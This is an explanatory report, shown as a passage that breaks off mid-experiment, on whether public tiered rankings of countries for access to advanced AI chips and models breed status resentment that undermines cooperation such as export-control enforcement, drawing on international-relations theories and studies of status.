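# Do public rankings of countries for AI access cause resentment that undermines cooperation?

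## What is a tiered AI access regime, and how could it damage cooperation?

A tiered AI access regime is a set of rules by which a government that controls advanced AI chips or models sorts other countries into tiers, each with different rights to obtain those chips or models. The fullest example is a US rule of January 2025, which put eighteen allies in a top tier, a group of adversaries in a bottom tier and nearly everyone else in between. The US government announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, but it has kept sorting countries by other means. One worry, which is more about pride than trade, is that a government ranked below its peers may take offence and then help less with what the ranking government wants from it, such as catching chip smugglers.

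### Chips, compute and models

An AI chip is a processor, usually a GPU (graphics processing unit), powerful enough to train or run advanced AI models. Compute is the processing power these chips supply. A company can own chips or rent compute over the internet from someone else's data centre. Training, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, uses more compute than any other part of making a model. Running one copy of the finished model takes much less, though a popular service runs many copies at once. A country with few chips may therefore be unable to train a leading model of its own but still be able to use other people's.

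Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas a chip is an object that a seller can decline to ship. Officials can count chips, and large clusters are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a great deal of electricity. A small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, so the few states with legal authority over those firms can set terms for everyone else. The United States has the most power to do so, because it also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

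A user can access a model either by holding a copy of its weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, or by sending requests to a model that stays on its developer's computers. Remote access is easy to switch off, which gives governments a second thing to withhold. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reported that the US government decides which NATO allies may use the models that are best at finding and exploiting security flaws. At first, only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate Claude Mythos, one such model from the American company Anthropic.

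The usual legal tool is the export licence, a government's permission to send a controlled item abroad or make it available there. Requiring a licence is less strict than a ban, because the seller can apply and officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. They often start from a published presumption of approval or denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department office that runs these controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026. The conditions include a cap on shipments at half of what American customers receive of the same product, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. For a friendly country, a licence requirement may mean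 only paperwork and a delay, though the delay matters more when a large data centre is needed by a certain date.

### Five forms of access rule

Access rules take at least five forms, which differ in how easily a country can see its own rank. Full rankings, whitelists and lists of suspect countries inherently rank countries in public. A club of states may or may not do so, and licences for individual firms do not.

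BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) ranked all countries. It revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explained that top-tier countries kept essentially unrestricted access, while each middle-tier country was capped at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A middle-tier country could double its cap through an agreement with Washington. The ranking was public, so any foreign ministry could look up its own country's place and its neighbours'.

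A whitelist is a published list of countries or firms that are exempt from a restriction. Visa-free travel is a familiar example. Countries left off the list are not labeled in any other way, but they can see which countries are on it.

A government can instead list only the countries it suspects, as the United States did in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The stated reason was diversion, which means passing a controlled item on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the rule cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in all five countries, so being listed is an accusation as well as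 a rank. The BIS press release (2026) mentions only data centres in "third countries" and names none of the five. The rule also covers rented compute. Chips bound for a data centre anywhere in the world now need a licence if the seller knows that the centre will supply significant processing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

A club admits states that accept its duties. The current example is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI. Its duties are soft. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, the signatories acknowledge the importance of cooperating to enforce their protections for sensitive technology, and they promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole range of AI technology. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*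 (2026) counted 24 member countries by June 2026 and reported that partners shipping AI goods through Panama would get faster processing. A club need not rank countries, because a state outside it may never have asked to join, but a club with grades of membership does rank them. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founding states and, beneath them, "guests" that included Taiwan, Canada and the EU. The National's June list had the EU as a member, so a guest can move up.

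Finally, a government can license individual firms or sites without mentioning countries. In June 2026, Washington let Anthropic release its Mythos 5 model to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). By July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). This form doesn't require a published country ranking, but a government whose firms are repeatedly refused can probably infer one.

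Real regimes mix the forms, and a country can rank high in one and low in another. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration, an agreement among ten states to guard sensitive AI technology against unauthorised transfer. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported the signing on 16 November 2026, the same day Washington unveiled the rule naming Singapore as a diversion risk.

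### The chain from rank to refusal

The claim that public tiers damage cooperation is really a chain of five steps:

1. A government publishes a ranking of countries.
2. Leaders or officials in a low-ranked country judge the placing unjust.
3. They resent it, over and above anything it costs them.
4. The resentment changes their government's policy.
5. The new policy means less cooperation with the government that did the ranking.

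Theories of status, meaning a state's standing in a ranking that others recognise, address why the third step should happen at all. But any step can fail to lead to the next, for fairly ordinary reasons.

A low-ranked government may consider its rank fair, or no worse than the ranks of its reference group, the states it compares itself with. In 2025, almost two dozen NATO members and India were in the middle tier. A middle-tier European government could therefore see many of its peers in the same tier, but it could also ask why eighteen countries ranked higher. Published criteria that apply to every country would make a low rank easier to accept, at least for a government that can see it doesn't meet them.

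Officials can judge their country's tier unjust without resenting it. They may treat it as a starting point for negotiation, particularly if the rule offers a way to get better terms, as the 2025 rule did with its doubled caps. They may also dismiss it if the administration that issued it is about to leave office, as in January 2025, when the administration had a week left.

A resentful country may then be unable to act on its resentment. Biden administration officials argued in early 2025 that China could not meet its own demand for advanced chips, let alone export many, which would leave an offended buyer with no other supplier. Hedging, or reducing dependence on one supplier by building or buying alternatives, takes years and a lot of money. The minister who feels slighted also seldom runs the customs service.

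A country put on a list of suspected chip diverters may cooperate more, contrary to the theory, because the obvious way off the list is to police chips harder. Something like this happened with the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the United States began to require licences for chips going there, over worries about the country's ties with China. Months of negotiation followed, which frustrated most parties, according to the Carnegie Endowment. By the end, G42, the leading Emirati AI company, had divested from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and taken Microsoft as a partner in exchange for Nvidia chips. The Emiratis moved closer to Washington, even though they may have resented the process.

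If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others (the figure is invented), the whole chain would have about a one in four chance of holding. But a rule covering every country means the chain could play out in well over a hundred places. Losing the help of one state on a smuggling route could also matter more than keeping the goodwill of fifty states far from any such route.

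### What would count as less cooperation

"Cooperation" is a vague word, and nobody can test the chain until it stands for things an outsider can observe. These seem the most useful:

- whether a state aligns its own export controls with those of the ranking government
- whether it enforces them against smugglers, with customs checks, raids and prosecutions
- whether its firms and agencies buy from the ranking country's suppliers or from a rival's
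- whether it takes part in joint safety testing of AI models
- whether it signs agreements on AI and technology protection
- how it votes, or uses a veto, on other issues

Issue linkage, in which a country withholds cooperation on one matter because of a grievance over another, would show up in votes and vetoes.

The six items are not equally informative. A signature is weak evidence because it takes little effort. A cap reduces purchases whether or not a country resents it, so the purchases that suggest resentment are those where a country buys less than its allowance or pays more for a rival's worse chips. Enforcement is probably the most informative item, since it takes staff and money and the ranking government badly wants it. It is also the easiest to relax quietly, which makes a decline hard to spot from outside.

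The list deliberately leaves out angry statements because they can mislead in both directions. A government may protest loudly to please its voters and carry on as before, or it may depend so heavily on American chips that it keeps quiet but cooperates slowly. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) collects early responses to the November 2026 rule, including two fairly mild statements that could easily be mistaken for action. A Singaporean spokesperson said that the country takes its international reputation seriously, and Thailand's vice-minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres.

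Ang also reports that Malaysia was checking with its customs officers whether imported chips had left the country again, and that Indonesian officials had raided a local office of Megaspeed as part of an inquiry that the FBI had requested. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, allegedly funnelled Nvidia chips to Chinese firms (it denies wrongdoing). Malaysia announced its checks three days before the rule came out, and the Indonesian raid took place earlier in the year, so neither was a reaction to the list. They can instead serve as a baseline. If the list damages cooperation, checks and raids like these should become rarer or slower.

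### Telling insult from loss

If cooperation falls after a government is placed in a low tier, a good rival explanation to insult is that the government minds the material loss, meaning the goods, money or security it forgoes because of its tier. Its ministers may talk about disrespect instead because that lets them speak for the nation, whereas complaining about lost data-centre investment would make them sound like lobbyists.

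Published ranks nearly always appear in the same document as restrictions, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a government resents its rank or objects to the restrictions. Singapore's response is hard to interpret because its reputation as a trusted business hub earns it money, and its government would have reason to defend that reputation even if nobody in it felt slighted. The distinction matters in practice because faster licences would placate a government that objects to the restrictions but might do little for one that resents its rank.

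To tell whether governments resent a low rank itself or the material loss that comes with it, researchers can look at governments that were ranked low but lost little. The Carnegie Endowment expected the 2025 rule to have a limited effect on most nations, because it mainly affected the few with the ambition and means to build major AI data centres. The rule's control on model weights had a threshold that no existing model met. A middle-tier government with no building plans therefore lost next to nothing, although it may value the option to build later, and investors may read a middling tier as a warning. If governments like that protested and then pulled back from cooperation, material loss is a poor explanation, but it is a good one if only governments with big plans did so.

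In the opposite case, countries lose access without being ranked against each other. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States" (The Business Times, *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos*, 2026). The order put Americans above everyone else but treated all foreign countries alike, so Britons and Brazilians, for example, could hardly complain about standing below a peer. If governments reacted as strongly to this order as to tiers that restricted their access about as much, ranking would seem to add little to their resentment. There was little time to observe this, because the release to "trusted partners" came about two weeks later.

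The hardest case to find is a demotion, a move from a higher class to a lower one, with no change in access. Only the status resentment explanation, not the material loss one, predicts trouble in such a case. The November 2026 list may come close for some countries. Morrison Foerster notes that it excludes shipments to qualifying buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent company, provided the exporter reports them. A listed country whose data centres mostly belong to American cloud companies could therefore keep most of its supply. Its own firms would need licences, however, so its access would still change somewhat. A better test would be a listed country that receives licences as quickly as it used to receive chips.

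## Why might a low rank offend a government that loses little by it?

If licensing did not delay a listed country's chip imports, the country would lose nothing its trade ministry could measure. Scholars who study status in international relations think its government might mind anyway, but they disagree about why and about what it would do next. Most of them developed their theories by studying great powers, such as Germany before 1914 or Russia and China today, so parts of those theories are hard to apply to a mid-sized country that wants to buy chips.

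### What a rank is, and who can grant it

In *Status in World Politics*, Paul, Larson and Wohlforth define status as "collective beliefs about a given state's ranking on valued attributes", such as wealth, military strength, culture and diplomatic influence. Scholars often call status a positional good because countries can't all rise in rank at once, even if they all get richer. A government can therefore lose standing because its neighbours move above it, without losing anything else.

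Status also depends on other people's opinions. A state can build an aircraft carrier by itself, but it becomes a major power only when others treat it as one. After the Second World War, France and the Republic of China (now confined to Taiwan) lacked the material strength to earn vetoes in the UN Security Council. As Paul and colleagues point out, they got vetoes because the existing great powers treated them as great powers.

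Status depends on what each government thinks the others think, so it matters whether a ranking is public. If Washington quietly refuses a licence, few people beyond the two governments and the companies involved need to hear of it, but if it publishes a list, every foreign ministry can read it and knows that the others have read it too. A ranking by the country that controls the chips probably affects opinion more than most rankings do, though no single government can set another's status.

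A low rank may offend a government even if the ranking government didn't mean to comment on anyone's standing. *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* treats rights that only some states enjoy as signals, so a government that claims such a right and doesn't get it learns that others reject its claim to the matching status. Officials who refuse the right only because they want to catch smugglers can still send that signal.

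A low rank might bother a government for two reasons. States with high standing get consulted and get their way more easily, so a government may worry that a low rank will reduce its influence. Leaders and voters also identify with their country and take a slight to it personally. Only this personal reaction is status resentment in the strict sense, because the worry about influence is about a material loss that has not happened yet. A minister may well feel both without knowing which is stronger.

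### Imitate, compete or change the subject

The best-known account of how states respond to low standing, Larson and Shevchenko's *Status Seekers* (2010), applies social identity theory, a psychological theory that people want their own groups to compare well with others. Larson and Shevchenko argue that a state unhappy with its standing can imitate the leading states in the hope of joining them. Their later book, *Quest for Status*, gives the example of Catherine the Great's attempts to westernise Russia. The state can also compete with the leaders at whatever gives them their standing, which among great powers has usually meant weapons and territory. Or it can promote a different measure of standing, one on which it does well. In the early 2000s, for example, Norwegian diplomats toyed with presenting their country as a "humanitarian superpower". The phrase met opposition at home, and the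 foreign minister who took over in 2005 reportedly asked them to use "humanitarian great power" instead.

A government in a low AI tier could copy American export controls and inspect its own data centres. It could instead subsidise a domestic chip and buy from Huawei in the meantime, or announce that good regulation is what really matters in AI and that it leads the world in it. The first response would increase cooperation with Washington, the second would reduce it, and the third could do either. Larson and Shevchenko expect states to imitate the elite club while it looks open to them and to compete with it once it looks closed. *Prestige Matters*, an International Security policy brief based on their article, argues that China and Russia are more likely to contribute to global governance when they expect it to raise their standing.

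Steven Ward, another political scientist, thinks they have misread the psychology and that the dates don't fit their explanation. In a published debate about his book (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues, *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*, 2019), he points out that competition often began well before anyone thought recognition was out of reach. Germany set out to acquire battleships and colonies in the 1890s, but its elites didn't become deeply pessimistic about British recognition until almost two decades later. Japan began building an empire in the same decade, long before crises over race and the treatment of Japanese immigrants convinced its leaders that others would never accept it as an equal.

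Ward argues that a country behaves differently when it believes others will never grant it the status it is due, a belief he calls "status immobility". It then rejects the existing order, by protesting against it or leaving it, and stops seeking recognition from the states that run it. This happens through domestic politics. When foreigners refuse a claim, hardliners can cite the refusal as proof that moderation doesn't work, and moderates find it harder to defend following the rules. The leaders may then change their minds, adopt the hardliners' policy to stay in office, or lose office to them. Ward explains Japan's departure from the League of Nations in 1933 this way, after the League rejected Japan's claim that its intervention in Manchuria was legitimate. By contrast, he argues, the United States' challenge to Britain in the 1890s ended peacefully because Britain gave way.

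States don't have feelings. Ward (2019), in *Logics of stratified identity management in world politics*, criticizes the whole field on this ground and asks instead how individuals with different interests and temperaments react when they worry about their country's standing. A technology minister might ignore a low tier that an opposition leader would campaign on. Resentment could then change policy even if most officials felt none, provided the few who felt it gained power.

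Despair of this kind took decades to build up in Germany and Japan. The January 2025 rule, which Washington dropped after four months, did not last long enough to cause it. A long series of rankings that always placed the same country low would be more likely to do so.

### Respect and fair rules

In *Respect and disrespect in international politics* (2011), Reinhard Wolf of Goethe University Frankfurt argues that governments care whether others treat them in line with their own sense of their importance. According to *Respect and Disrespect in International Relations*, the university's page about his research, people always believe they have a moral claim to respect, so disrespect feels like injustice. That sense of injustice distinguishes resentment from disappointment, so a government may be furious about a middling rank it thinks is undeserved yet accept a low one it thinks it has earned.

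In his later book, *Status, States and Moral Sentiments*, Wolf compares three cases and reports that in each, policymakers gave up some of their country's material interests to resist a relationship they found disrespectful. If he is right, a government might turn down chips it needs rather than accept insulting terms, which material interests alone could not explain. Three cases can show that governments sometimes do this, but not how often. Wolf also finds that being treated with respect promotes trust and cooperation, so the ranking government may be able to repair some of the harm without changing anyone's tier.

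In *Ascending Order* (2022), Rohan Mukherjee of the London School of Economics (LSE) asks what makes an unequal international order tolerable to rising powers. He thinks their behavior depends on whether an institution is open, meaning that newcomers can join the leading group, and procedurally fair, meaning that it treats them without bias. In LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), his example of openness is the International Monetary Fund, which makes room for new leaders by tying votes to economic power. On fairness, he ranks the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, above the Security Council with its vetoes.

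Mukherjee expects a rising state to cooperate with an institution that is open and fair. If the institution is fair but closed, the state tries to widen the membership, and if it is open but unfair, the state tries to change how it makes decisions. Mukherjee expects the state to protest or undermine the institution only if it is both closed and unfair. In the two mixed cases, a dissatisfied government works for reform from inside, and a ministry that lobbies for better placement on a chip list is still cooperating in most of the ways that matter to Washington.

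Mukherjee's historical cases, which Carnegie India's *Rising Powers and the International Order* (2022) summarises, are the United States in the nineteenth century, Japan and naval arms control between the wars, and India and the nuclear order. The Japanese case is the closest to a published tier list. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan agreed to three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States were each allowed. This ranked countries as explicitly as any chip quota, yet Japan lived with it for more than a decade. Japan had, however, helped negotiate the ratio. On Mukherjee's account, a tier list that one government writes alone would be harder to accept, because the countries on it had no part in making it.

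### Allies who try harder

Many countries in a middle AI tier are friends of the United States, and most are neither its rivals nor rising powers. Scholars who study hierarchy among friends describe the experience of ranking below another state differently. In *Hierarchy in International Relations*, Lake describes a bargain in which a dominant state supplies order and security, and subordinate states comply with its wishes in return. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, uses the language of social contracts to explain that the dominant state's authority is legitimate because both sides gain.

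In support of this, Lake found that across a large set of countries, states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence, relative to the size of their economies, than states outside them. They seem to trade a little sovereignty for protection. A government that thinks this way has no reason to find subordination humiliating, and it can treat help with chip controls as part of what it gives in return. A low tier would bother it mainly because it suggested the protection was getting worse.

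Lake's bargain is between one leader and one follower, and it leaves out how followers feel about each other. According to research on small states, they compete to be noticed as useful because they can't hope to become great powers. *Through Thick and Thin* (2019), from the American think tank the Foreign Policy Research Institute, calls Denmark a "super Atlanticist" because it supports American policy unequivocally and takes serious risks to keep its special relationship with Washington. It calls Norway and the Netherlands, among others, merely "Atlanticist" because they have sometimes declined to support American policies or have condemned them. Denmark's greater support led to more deaths in Afghanistan, where it lost 44 service members and Norway lost 10, according to *Reputation and status in Denmark’s strategic culture*. Estonia belongs with Denmark in the more eager group.

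The rewards are real but rather intangible. Knut Vollebæk, a Norwegian foreign minister in the 1990s, later recalled that the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, had asked him for help with Haiti. He had no great interest in Haiti but agreed, and found that he could raise other matters with her, including salmon. President Obama told a Norwegian prime minister in 2011 that Norway punched above its weight, though he also said this about Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and the Philippines.

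A low rank can make an ally like this try harder, because it shows the government that the leader is keeping track and that there is something to gain. It can also offend the ally more than it would an indifferent country, because the ally has already spent money and lost lives trying to be noticed. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on whether the government expects its next effort to be rewarded.

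Denmark's own past shows that criticism can work. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts that Denmark raised its defence spending only three times during the Cold War, in 1951, 1960 and 1973. Each time it was responding to sharply worded diplomatic notes, pressure and NATO assessments, while its view of the threat stayed the same. But diplomatic notes are mostly private, and a government can give in to one without its voters learning of the criticism. It is also hard to treat the eager allies' efforts as status-seeking, because Estonia, for example, borders Russia and has good reason to please its protector whether or not it cares about standing.

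### When a low rank should offend most

Put together, these theories suggest when a low tier should cause the most offence for a given number of chips.

A low rank should cause more offence when close peers rank higher. *Challenges from Below* (2021) observes that explanations of why rising powers grow dissatisfied mostly focus on how they compare themselves with established powers. Small states, however, compare themselves mainly with neighbours and similar countries. *King in the North*, for example, studies the competition for status between Denmark, Norway and Sweden from 1970 to 2010. An Estonian official is unlikely to resent ranking below the United States but might resent ranking below Denmark. In January 2025, Denmark and Norway were in the top tier, while Estonia was in the middle one.

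The offense should also grow when a country's past loyalty seems not to have improved its rank. This follows from Wolf's idea that respect is owed, and from the small allies' habit of giving support first and expecting something in return later. A country that sent troops when asked has a specific grievance if a country that sent none ranks above it.

Unclear criteria should make a low rank more offensive, because nobody can check whether the ranking was fair, and hardliners can offer the most insulting explanation. This prediction is less certain than the others, because vague criteria also let a government tell its voters that its rank was a bureaucratic accident. That is harder to do when the ranking government has published a specific reason, such as repeated chip smuggling through the country's ports.

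The most widely supported prediction is that a low rank offends a government more when it has no way to rise. Larson and Shevchenko, Ward, and Mukherjee all treat blocked advancement as central, though they disagree about whether it leads to competition, rejection or protest.

A demotion may offend a government more than a rank that was always low. *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020) argues that whether a state is rising or declining shapes the risks it will take for status, and uses this to explain why Russia has been more confrontational than China. The argument is about national power in general, but if something similar holds for access tiers, a country that has just dropped a tier would react more sharply than one that has always been in the lower tier and expects to climb.

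### Three allies with the same needs

Suppose a chip-exporting country has three allies, Arland, Brenia and Corva, and each wants 20,000 advanced chips over the next two years. The exporter puts Arland in the top tier with no limit, Brenia in the second with a cap of 50,000, and Corva in the third with a cap of 30,000. All three get all the chips they want, equally fast. Arland and Brenia are neighbours of similar size, and both sent troops to the exporter's last war, while Corva stayed out of it. The exporter publishes no criteria and offers no way to move up.

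The table shows how Brenia would respond to the current list under each theory, and how it might respond if the exporter published criteria and a route into the top tier. Some entries extend the theories beyond the great powers they were meant to cover.

| Theory | With no criteria and no way up | With criteria and a way up |
|---|---|---|
| Only material loss matters | No reaction | No reaction |
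| Larson and Shevchenko | Competes, or promotes a yardstick on which it does well | Copies Arland's policies |
| Ward | Little at first; after repeated refusals, hardliners push it to leave joint bodies | Moderates can argue for patience |
| Wolf | Anger, and a willingness to pay a price to show it | Less anger, if the criteria give credit for its loyalty |
| Mukherjee | Protests and tries to discredit the list | Cooperates, and perhaps asks for changes |
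| Lake | Keeps complying while the protection is worth it | The same |
| Small-ally research | Tries harder for a while, then resents getting nothing for it | Tries harder |

Corva ranks lowest, yet it may be less offended than Brenia. It never competed for the exporter's approval, so it has less reason to feel cheated. If so, measuring resentment by tier would put the two in the wrong order. Arland has no complaint, but it too might keep making an effort, since Brenia would like its place.

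Calm in the weeks after a government publishes a tier list is weak evidence that the list will do no harm. Wolf and Mukherjee would expect trouble from Brenia early on. But Brenia could also go on cooperating for the first few months because it doesn't care about rank, because it values the bargain, because its hardliners have yet to win the argument, or because it is still trying to impress. In the last two cases, trouble would come only after the exporter had turned down Brenia's requests for promotion a few times.

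### Is status too vague to explain anything?

A reader might object that low rank has now been used to explain imitation, competition, withdrawal and extra loyalty, which is nearly everything a government could do. MacDonald and Parent raise a similar objection in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, a review of four recent books, including Ward's and Larson and Shevchenko's. They find the proposed causal pathways promising but often in tension with one another.

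They accept that the basic ingredients of status are well understood, but argue that the agreed definition hides a contradiction between status as membership of a group and status as standing within a ranking. If the top access tier is a club, the exporter can admit Brenia without Arland losing anything, and one grievance disappears. If it is a ranking, each admission makes the top tier worth a little less to those already in it, and the countries still outside feel more conspicuous. Some years before this critique, Paul and colleagues had already allowed for both kinds of status. In their account, membership softens the rivalry, but members of a club still compete for position within it. That seems right, but it means that nobody can predict the effect of widening a tier without knowing which kind of status its members care about.

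A second objection is that status is hard to separate from ordinary interests. Kanti Bajpai, of the National University of Singapore, raised it against Ward in the debate that Wohlforth and colleagues published. China may be building aircraft carriers to protect itself or to be recognised as a great power, and observers can't tell which from the ships alone. Bajpai also notes that Ward casts doubt on the material explanation in each of his historical cases but later concedes that material factors probably played a part.

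Ward replies that he looks for the moment when a government dropped a cautious policy that had been serving it well, then examines what happened just before. He says he never tried to divide a country's whole foreign policy between status and other motives. In December 1912, Kaiser Wilhelm II called a war council, which other scholars have read as a response to Russia's growing army. Ward argues that no new military intelligence prompted it and that the trigger was the Kaiser's anger at a reminder that Britain would not treat Germany as an equal. Historians can dispute that reading, and documents could show it to be wrong.

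Other scholars ask different questions about status. Beaumont (2020), in *The Grammar of Status Competition*, agrees that international hierarchies are ambiguous and studies how people construct them in domestic debates. MacDonald and Parent suspect that their colleagues have overlooked the ways status can promote cooperation. Freedman (2025) explores that possibility for climate policy in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, arguing that states could come to compete over green energy because what earns status can change.

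Published AI tiers are less vague than other signs of status, because the ranking is written down and doesn't have to be inferred from embassy counts or state visits. Material interests are still hard to separate from status, but Ward's method suggests what evidence to look for. Suppose a low-tier government cancels joint inspections that it needed to keep receiving chips. If a new ranking came out the week before, and no shipment had been refused, status would be the more likely reason.

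## Do studies show that status concerns change how states behave?

Ward's method can show that an insult changed one government's behaviour on one occasion, but not how often this happens, because scholars tend to pick cases where they expect to find it. Researchers have looked for a general pattern by analysing statistics on two centuries of armed disputes and running experiments with officials, voters and university staff. Much of this work suggests that status affects behaviour, but most of it concerns conflict, while a chip exporter mainly wants to know whether foreign customs officers will keep inspecting shipments.

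### What embassy counts measure

Nobody can observe a country's status directly, so most statistical studies estimate it by counting the diplomatic missions the country receives. The theory is that governments spend their limited embassy budgets on countries they think matter.

Jonathan Renshon, an American political scientist, refined this count for his book *Fighting for Status*. Its *Introduction* (2017) argues that recognition by a high-ranking state raises a country's standing more than recognition by a low-ranking one, and that states compete with their peers rather than with all other states. To account for the first point, Renshon used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a state a high score if it receives diplomats from states that themselves score highly. For the second, he used an algorithm that sorted states into peer groups based on which states exchanged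 diplomats.

Some of the results look wrong. Robert Trager, reviewing the book in Levy, Barnhart and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 23*, notes that Bavaria ranks first in the world in 1817, while England, which had just helped defeat Napoleon, ranks fifth. The algorithm also puts each state in only one peer group per year, so Prussia appears only among the German states, although it was also competing with the great powers. The same problem would arise if an Estonian official compared Estonia with Latvia on some matters and with Denmark on others.

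Embassies also reflect things other than prestige. *Dependent Diplomacy* (2013) observes that governments use diplomatic ties to signal approval or disapproval of a regime, largely taking cues from their diplomatic partners. Marina Duque bases her theory of status on these ties. According to a note on her book from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, she treats status as recognition and argues that it depends mainly on relations between states, which is why some countries' standing doesn't match their resources. On this view, recognition spreads through existing ties because governments recognise states that others already recognise. A low tier from Washington could then also lower a country's standing in other capitals, though a country with many ties would have some protection.

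Embassy counts change slowly, which is the main problem with using them to study AI tiers. The January 2025 rule put Denmark and Estonia in different tiers, but both had American embassies before the rule and kept them afterwards.

Surveys can pick up faster changes by asking people how they rank countries or how much respect they feel they get. But status depends on what people think others think, and a survey of private opinions can miss that. Respondents are also seldom the officials who make policy. *Remeasuring Status*, Yu's master's thesis from June 2025, combines material capabilities with diplomatic recognition over five decades. This gives a fuller picture of a state's position but makes status harder to separate from power.

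Leaders' own words are also hard to interpret. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Sazonov, warned his colleagues that if Russia abandoned Serbia it would "take second place among the Powers". Renshon takes this as evidence that Russia went to war mostly over status. Jack Levy, who introduced the debate, thinks Sazonov was worried about losing influence in the Balkans, and points out that Sazonov said little about status or honour in his report to the tsar the next day.

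### Status deficits and armed disputes

Renshon's main statistical measure is the status deficit, the gap between a state's rank in power and its rank in recognition. A state that ranks third among ten peers in military and economic strength but seventh in diplomatic recognition has a deficit of four places. He tested whether states with larger deficits start more militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to wars.

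Renshon reports that states with a status deficit are more likely to start disputes at every level of intensity, even after controlling for other likely causes. A deficit within a state's peer group predicted disputes better than a deficit in the worldwide ranking, which supports the idea that governments care most about their standing among similar states. The pattern held even in groups of states that rarely fight. Renshon also found that starting and winning a dispute raised a state's standing, so fighting for status may not be irrational.

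Trager's most serious objection is that the deficit rises automatically when a state grows stronger. If the state in the example had climbed from fifth to third in power while its embassies stayed the same, its deficit would have doubled from two places to four. It might then start disputes because it had become strong enough to win them, whatever its leaders felt about its standing. Trager also notes that the book's results show no effect before the First World War, when leaders are supposed to have cared most about prestige, though Renshon maintains in the introduction that the effect doesn't change significantly over time.

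Earlier research is inconclusive. Renshon lists eight previous lines of work on mismatches between status and power. Four found that larger mismatches went with more conflict or a greater sense of threat, one found that they went with less conflict, one found no relationship and two had mixed results. They covered different periods and sets of countries, so they are not really repeated tests of one claim.

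*Power Positions* measures prestige by states' shared membership of international organisations between 1885 and 1992, and finds that large differences in prestige are associated with less conflict. This is in tension with Renshon's finding but doesn't directly contradict it, because two states can be far apart in a ranking that both accept, whereas a state with a status deficit has less status than its strength would lead it to expect. If both findings are right, a hierarchy with large gaps does less harm than one whose members think they are ranked wrongly.

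### After a humiliation

Joslyn Barnhart, who also took part in the debate, studies single events. In *Humiliation and Third-Party Aggression* (2017), she argues that a publicly humiliating event calls a state's image into question and makes the state more likely to reassert its status, possibly against a state that had nothing to do with the humiliation. According to an account of her work on colonial expansion in H-Diplo/ISSF, a review forum for scholars of international relations, a humiliated state would prefer revenge on whoever humiliated it. If the offender is too strong, the humiliated state takes territory from a third party instead, partly out of anger and partly to avoid looking weak. Barnhart thinks this best explains how France and Germany behaved in the scramble for Africa.

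A country that depends on American chips can't easily retaliate against its supplier either. It might instead link the dispute to other issues or act at another country's expense, and researchers who looked only at chip controls would miss these responses.

Barnhart's later book complicates the prediction. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XXIII 48* summarises her as arguing that humiliated states often withdraw at first, then some turn aggressive while others accept their lower position. The reviewers found it hard to predict which path a state would take. For AI access, withdrawal may matter more than aggression, because a government that withdraws could stop sharing information without attacking anyone. However, being placed in a middle tier for chip access is a much smaller humiliation than losing a war.

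In *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences*, Masterson (2022) used survey and laboratory experiments on individuals and found that humiliation increased their preference for conflict. The experiments relied on feelings of humiliation carrying over into unrelated decisions, so that participants' choices weren't simply a calculated reply to the insult. Masterson argues that this increased preference for conflict shrinks the bargaining range, the set of deals both sides prefer to fighting. By the same logic, an offended minister might reject inspection terms they would otherwise have accepted.

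### Officials with their own money at stake

Renshon's *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015) used subjects who were closer to real decision makers. He recruited 77 people from a Harvard programme for senior officials and military officers, plus 64 Boston-area adults with similar demographic backgrounds. He randomly assigned each person to write about a work situation in which they might lose status among their peers, one in which they might gain it, or an ordinary working day.

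They then played a game in which each person started with half an island and $10, in the form of 100 soldiers worth ten cents each. On every turn, a player could stop and keep the remaining money, or send up to fifteen soldiers to try to capture more land. Anyone who took the whole island would win $200. Renshon set the odds so that players lost ground every turn, and nobody won the prize. He used the number of soldiers each player used up to measure how long that person kept spending money on a losing effort.

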